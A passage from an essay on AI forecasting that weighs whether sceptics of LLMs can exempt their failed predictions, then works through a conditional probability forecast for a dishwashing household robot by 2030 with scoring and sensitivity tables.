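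The results hardly separate LeCun's views from those of the person whose post had provoked the bet, because the score tests and the two physical tasks came out much as both would have predicted. The two milestones that clearly failed are both physical, which seems to favour LeCun, but the other man expected the same thing. He replied that driving and handling objects need excellent models of the visual world, whereas a dangerous AI might need only extraordinary skill at software.

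### When is a system no longer an LLM?

A critic whose prediction fails can reply that the successful system isn't the kind of LLM he meant. LeCun's remark about systems that are "no longer pure LLMs" suggests this reply. Marcus argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) that recent models improved because they could run code, which is a symbolic tool.

GPT-3 did little more than imitate text, and no model has won Olympiad gold by imitation alone. People who said in 2020 that imitation would never be enough may have been right. Those who said then that models trained the same way only had to get bigger left out reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, though they sometimes call that scaling too.

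The reply is worthless, though, if the critic can use it every time. If he counts each LLM failure as a success for his view, but voids the forecast by reclassifying the system whenever it succeeds, his view fits every outcome equally well and the Bayes factor is 1.

A critic earns the exemption only if he said beforehand which systems his claim covered and what addition would take a system outside it. His case is much stronger if he also predicted that the addition would work. Dreyfus meets this test on symbolic AI. His target was explicit rules, so the success of networks that learn from examples doesn't count against him. Marcus meets it on tools, since he was asking for hybrids long before LLMs existed. But tools can't explain the gold medal result at the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025) reports in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that OpenAI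 researcher Alexander Wei described the winner as a reasoning LLM that worked without tools or internet access.

The remaining issue is reinforcement learning, where LeCun's case is weak. He had been advising researchers to rely on it as little as possible and to plan with world models instead, so its success with LLMs can't vindicate him. Whatever he meant by an LLM in 2022, he made his January 2025 forecast four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so that forecast was about a field that already trained LLMs with reinforcement learning. The 2025 sceptics have an even weaker case. Ruthenis discussed reinforcement learning at length, and Lunt dismissed chain-of-thought reasoning as a "hack" on the same architecture, so both forecasts cover today's models.

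Lunt did name one exemption in advance. He wasn't sure that a model that kept a persistent internal state between tokens should still be called an LLM. If such a system succeeds in 2027, he could fairly point to that statement. For Ana's condition, "LLMs alone" has to include models with reinforcement learning and ordinary software tools, and exclude those with a separate world model, because LeCun drew that distinction before the results were in.

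Believers in fast scaling have an exemption as well. Since August 2026, Lifland and colleagues have made their forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. They had been unclear about this before. If governments or companies deliberately slow AI development in 2027, a missed date won't count against the forecasters. They stated this condition in time, but somebody will still have to judge whether a slowdown was deliberate or the technology just took longer than forecast.

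## A forecast to 2030 worked from start to finish

Ana's forecasts for the household robot have so far used invented numbers. Washing up is easier to forecast from evidence than a list of ten chores, because companies have shown robots doing parts of the job and other people have published forecasts for something close to it. It should also distinguish between the two approaches if LeCun is right that skill with words doesn't carry over to washing plates. Ana's probabilities are still illustrative, but the facts about robots and the other people's forecasts are real.

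### What home robots can do in late 2026

In January, The Robot Report (2026) noted that companies had struggled to put any robots except vacuum cleaners into homes. A month later, Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, assessed six household tasks. Robots did best at folding laundry and tidying a bedroom, which they could do fairly reliably in the laboratory and sometimes in unfamiliar homes. Kitchen cleaning was rated a grade lower because no single robot could load the dishwasher, put clean things away and wipe the surfaces.

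The American company Figure had the most complete dishwashing demonstration. Its humanoid loaded and unloaded a dishwasher, added detergent and started the cycle, though it was about 40% slower than a person. It didn't handle forks or knives, and Figure hadn't shown it working in a second kitchen. A robot from the company Sunday did handle cutlery, and Sunday said it could do so in houses it had never seen, but it was at least four times slower than a person.

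Robots have since moved closer to ordinary homes. Shen and Du (2026), in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, described a robot in a model apartment in Wuhan that served bread and reheated chicken in under eight minutes, cleared the table and loaded the dishwasher. They wrote in June that the first 100 of these robots had entered household testing, but a day later People's Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) described what appears to be the same trial as planned for the third quarter. In September, Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026) gave a price of €26 an hour for a humanoid cleaner. Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, reported on a San Francisco company with a similar service, and ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) covered a robot whose maker says it can load washing machines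 and chop vegetables.

This is weak evidence that any robot can wash up unaided in an unfamiliar kitchen, because developers can practise in a model apartment and a person can take over remotely when a hired robot gets stuck. Production figures don't help much either. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* reports that more than 20,000 humanoids were built in 2025, ten times as many as the year before, while real-world use grew by 10%.

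### What other forecasters expect

Yarrow Bouchard collected several forecasts in a comment on titotal's post about the LEAP survey. In late 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032. Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley, usually an optimist about robots, thought a humanoid for household chores would take about another decade. If the chance of success is the same every year, a median wait of six and a half years implies a 35% chance of success in the four years to the end of 2030, and a median wait of ten years implies a 24% chance.

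A survey of economists and others seems more hopeful. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, much as LEAP did. In the moderate scenario, robots can wash dishes as quickly, cheaply and reliably as people. Economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61%, and superforecasters gave them 55%. But they were forecasting which scenario a panel of experts would choose as the best overall match, and a panel could choose "moderate" because of progress in software alone.

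Bouchard also argues that even the slow scenario is so ambitious that it may have pulled everyone's answers upwards, and would put the chance of achieving its capabilities below 1 in 1,000. That looks too low for the dishwasher part, which robots have partly demonstrated, but the scenario includes many other capabilities.

The 112 forecasters who answered Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning* gave a 74% chance that a robot that learns new tasks from video and costs under $20,000 will be on sale by then. The price is the easier condition to meet, since the Chinese company Unitree already sells a humanoid for $13,500. A robot could meet both conditions and still drop plates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP has also run a survey wave on robotics, and its forecasts would be a natural check on Ana's.

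### The milestone and the condition

Ana's milestone, M, is that by 31 December 2030 a robot clears the table after a meal for four, washes the dishes by hand or in the kitchen's own machine, and puts them away, in at least 18 of 20 kitchens. The other rules are:

- A judge draws the kitchens at random from volunteers' homes, after the developers have fixed the software.
- The robot gets a ten-minute tour of each kitchen, and nobody steers it after that.
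- It breaks no more than two items in all.
- Leaving out the wash cycle, it takes at most 1.5 times as long as a typical adult in the same kitchen.
- The judge offers the test every December, with a prize. If nobody enters, the milestone hasn't happened.

The speed rule refers to time because "40% slower" is ambiguous. A robot that takes 40% longer than a person would pass, but one that works at 60% of a person's speed takes 1.67 times as long and would fail. The prize is there so that M doesn't fail just because no company tries.

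The standard of 18 kitchens out of 20 is demanding, because a robot that succeeds in 90% of kitchens would pass the test only about two times in three. If each kitchen involves 40 objects and one mishandled object ruins the job, the robot needs about 99.7% reliability per object to succeed in 90% of kitchens. Rivière and Denain report 99.4% reliability for a robot that folds napkins and 95% for one that folds T-shirts and shorts. With those rates per object, a robot would succeed in 79% and 13% of kitchens, respectively. LeCun's argument about errors in LLMs used the same arithmetic. Both calculations ignore the possibility of correcting mistakes, such as by picking up a dropped fork.

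The condition also needs rewriting so that a judge can settle it by 2031 whether or not a robot passes the kitchen test. Most leading companies, including Figure and Google DeepMind, control their robots with *vision-language-action models*, which are first trained on images and text, then trained further to produce movements. The robot maker 1X instead derives movements from a model that generates video of what should happen next.

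Ana's C is that, in an independent comparison at the end of 2030, the best controller that derives its movements from predictions of what will happen next scores at least ten percentage points higher than the best one that doesn't. Both control the same robot arm on 50 short tasks that are new to them, and either may use a language model to interpret instructions. C counts a video generator as a world model, which LeCun wouldn't, but this looser definition is easier to judge.

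FutureSearch gave AMI a 21% chance of beating the best LLMs on some benchmark before 2028. Ana's C allows any developer and three more years, but it counts only robot tasks and requires a clear margin. She gives it 30%.

### A starting probability

Counting years of failure gave the ten-chore robot an 11% chance by the end of 2030, and Ana keeps that figure for washing up. Past optimism about robots gives her little reason to raise it. AI100's *Home Robots 2030 (Annotated)*, from a Stanford panel in 2016, reported signs that the slow growth of home robots would change within fifteen years. Ten years later, vacuum cleaners were still the only established kind. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee says that writing about self-driving cars and delivery robots has led him to expect such things always to take longer than people think. The roboticist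 Rodney Brooks warns that scaling up is far harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers. His warning matters less here because the kitchen test needs only one good robot.

To project a trend, Ana starts with a guess that today's best robot would succeed 5% of the time in the test kitchens. Reaching 90% in four years would require its log-odds of success to rise by 5.1, or about 1.3 a year. FrontierMath scores rose by about 3.2 a year on the same scale in 2025. Her median guess for robots is 0.9 a year, and she puts the chance that the true pace is within a factor of two of that at about two-thirds. This implies a 30% chance that robots improve fast enough.

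The average of 11% and 30% is about 20%.

### Does the correction for slow forecasts carry over?

For mathematics and coding, the record justified halving the expected wait. The same adjustment here would raise the probability from 20% to 36%, but it is doubtful for robots. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, point out that robots are physical objects, so they can't be copied as easily as software. The kitchen test needs few robots, but a shortage would slow the collection of training data.

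Robots also practise more slowly than LLMs. An LLM can attempt millions of mathematics problems while a program checks the answers. A robot needs minutes for each attempt and may break the plates, and somebody has to reset the kitchen afterwards. Simulated practice avoids this, but Rivière and Denain say that simulation carries over to reality more reliably for moving around than for handling objects. The XPT's forecasters were also too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, and laundry robots did not arrive by the date that researchers predicted in 2016.

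On the other hand, robots depend more on software than hydrogen plants do. Rivière and Denain see early signs that in robotics, as in language processing in the last decade, adapting a broadly trained model is starting to beat training a new one for each task. In 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, the Toyota Research Institute found that a broadly trained model did at least as well as specialist models on nearly every task. If the comparison with language holds, robots could soon surprise forecasters as LLMs did.

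Ana gives a 40% chance that the full correction applies and 40% that none does. She gives the remaining 20% to robots taking twice as long as expected, which would turn 20% into 11%:

0.4 × 36% + 0.4 × 20% + 0.2 × 11% ≈ 25%

### The forecast under each view

If C is true, most of the leading companies are now using the weaker method, and the better one may arrive late. LeCun hopes for industrial applications in 2027, according to FutureSearch, whose own median date for AMI's first public release is later than that. Ana gives a 35% chance that, if C is true, world models pull ahead early enough for someone to build a kitchen robot around them. She gives the robot a 30% chance in that case and 5% otherwise:

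P(M | C) = 0.35 × 30% + 0.65 × 5% ≈ 14%

One economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues similarly doubted that LLM-based AI without world models could become reliable enough for the rapid scenario.

The other conditional forecast then follows from the law of total probability:

P(M | not C) = (25% − 0.3 × 14%) / 0.7 ≈ 30%

Ana keeps the two forecasts in this order because the winner might complete only 35% of the short tasks against the loser's 25%, and such a robot would be nowhere near ready for a stranger's kitchen. The reverse order would also be reasonable, since a win for world models would also be evidence that robots using them work well.

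Other people will give C a different weight. The table keeps 14% and 30% fixed, and its last two columns show how a result at the end of 2028 would change that weight.

| Weight on C now | Chance of the robot by the end of 2030 | Weight on C if the robot passes by 2028 | Weight on C if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 1% | 5% |
| 10% | 28% | 3% | 11% |
| 20% | 27% | 6% | 21% |
| 30% | 25% | 10% | 31% |
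| 40% | 24% | 14% | 42% |
| 50% | 22% | 20% | 52% |

Raising the weight tenfold, from 5% to 50%, lowers the forecast by only seven points.

### What the 2028 test could show

The last two columns assume a 2% chance of passing by the end of 2028 if C is true and 8% if it is false. Both are low because today's robots are far from passing. A pass would be strong evidence against C, with a Bayes factor of 4, but a failure would be almost no evidence for it, with a factor of 98/92, or about 1.07. Ana would learn more about the robot itself from a failure, and would lower her forecast for 2030 from 25% to about 20%.

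It would help if the judge also recorded how the robot works. Suppose Ana splits the 2% into 0.5% for a robot without a world model and 1.5% for one with a world model, and the 8% into 7% and 1%. If a robot without a world model passes in 2028, her weight on C falls from 30% to 3%. If a robot with one passes, her weight rises to 39%.

### Scoring the forecast

At the end of 2030, the judge scores the conditional forecast whose condition came true and voids the other. The log scores in the table also include Ana's 30% forecast for C.

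| Outcome | Ana's probability | Forecast that counts | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C true, robot passes | 4% | 14% | 0.74 | −3.17 |
| C true, robot doesn't pass | 26% | 14% | 0.02 | −1.35 |
| C false, robot passes | 21% | 30% | 0.49 | −1.56 |
| C false, robot doesn't pass | 49% | 30% | 0.09 | −0.71 |

Her overall forecast of 25% gets a Brier score of 0.56 if the robot passes and 0.06 if it doesn't. If nobody runs the comparison of controllers, this is the only forecast about the robot that can be scored.

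### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Input | Range | Chance of the robot by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on C | 5% to 50% | 29% to 22% |
| Chance of the robot if C is true | 10% to 40% | 24% to 33% |
| Share of test kitchens in which today's best robot would succeed | 1% to 20% | 18% to 36% |
| Wait compared with the starting forecast | double to half | 11% to 36% |

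The forecast depends most on whether robots arrive earlier than predicted, as AI's results in mathematics did. That assumption moves the forecast by 25 points, while the weight given to world models moves it by seven. Someone who trusts LLMs and someone who trusts world models would therefore learn more about 2030 by discussing how quickly robots can practise than by arguing about which approach is right.

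Today's success rate matters nearly as much, and so does the wording of the test. If dropping the speed limit from the test raised that rate from 5% to 20%, the forecast would rise from 25% to 36%. Anyone with a robot and 20 volunteers could measure the success rate in 2027, which isn't true of the other inputs.
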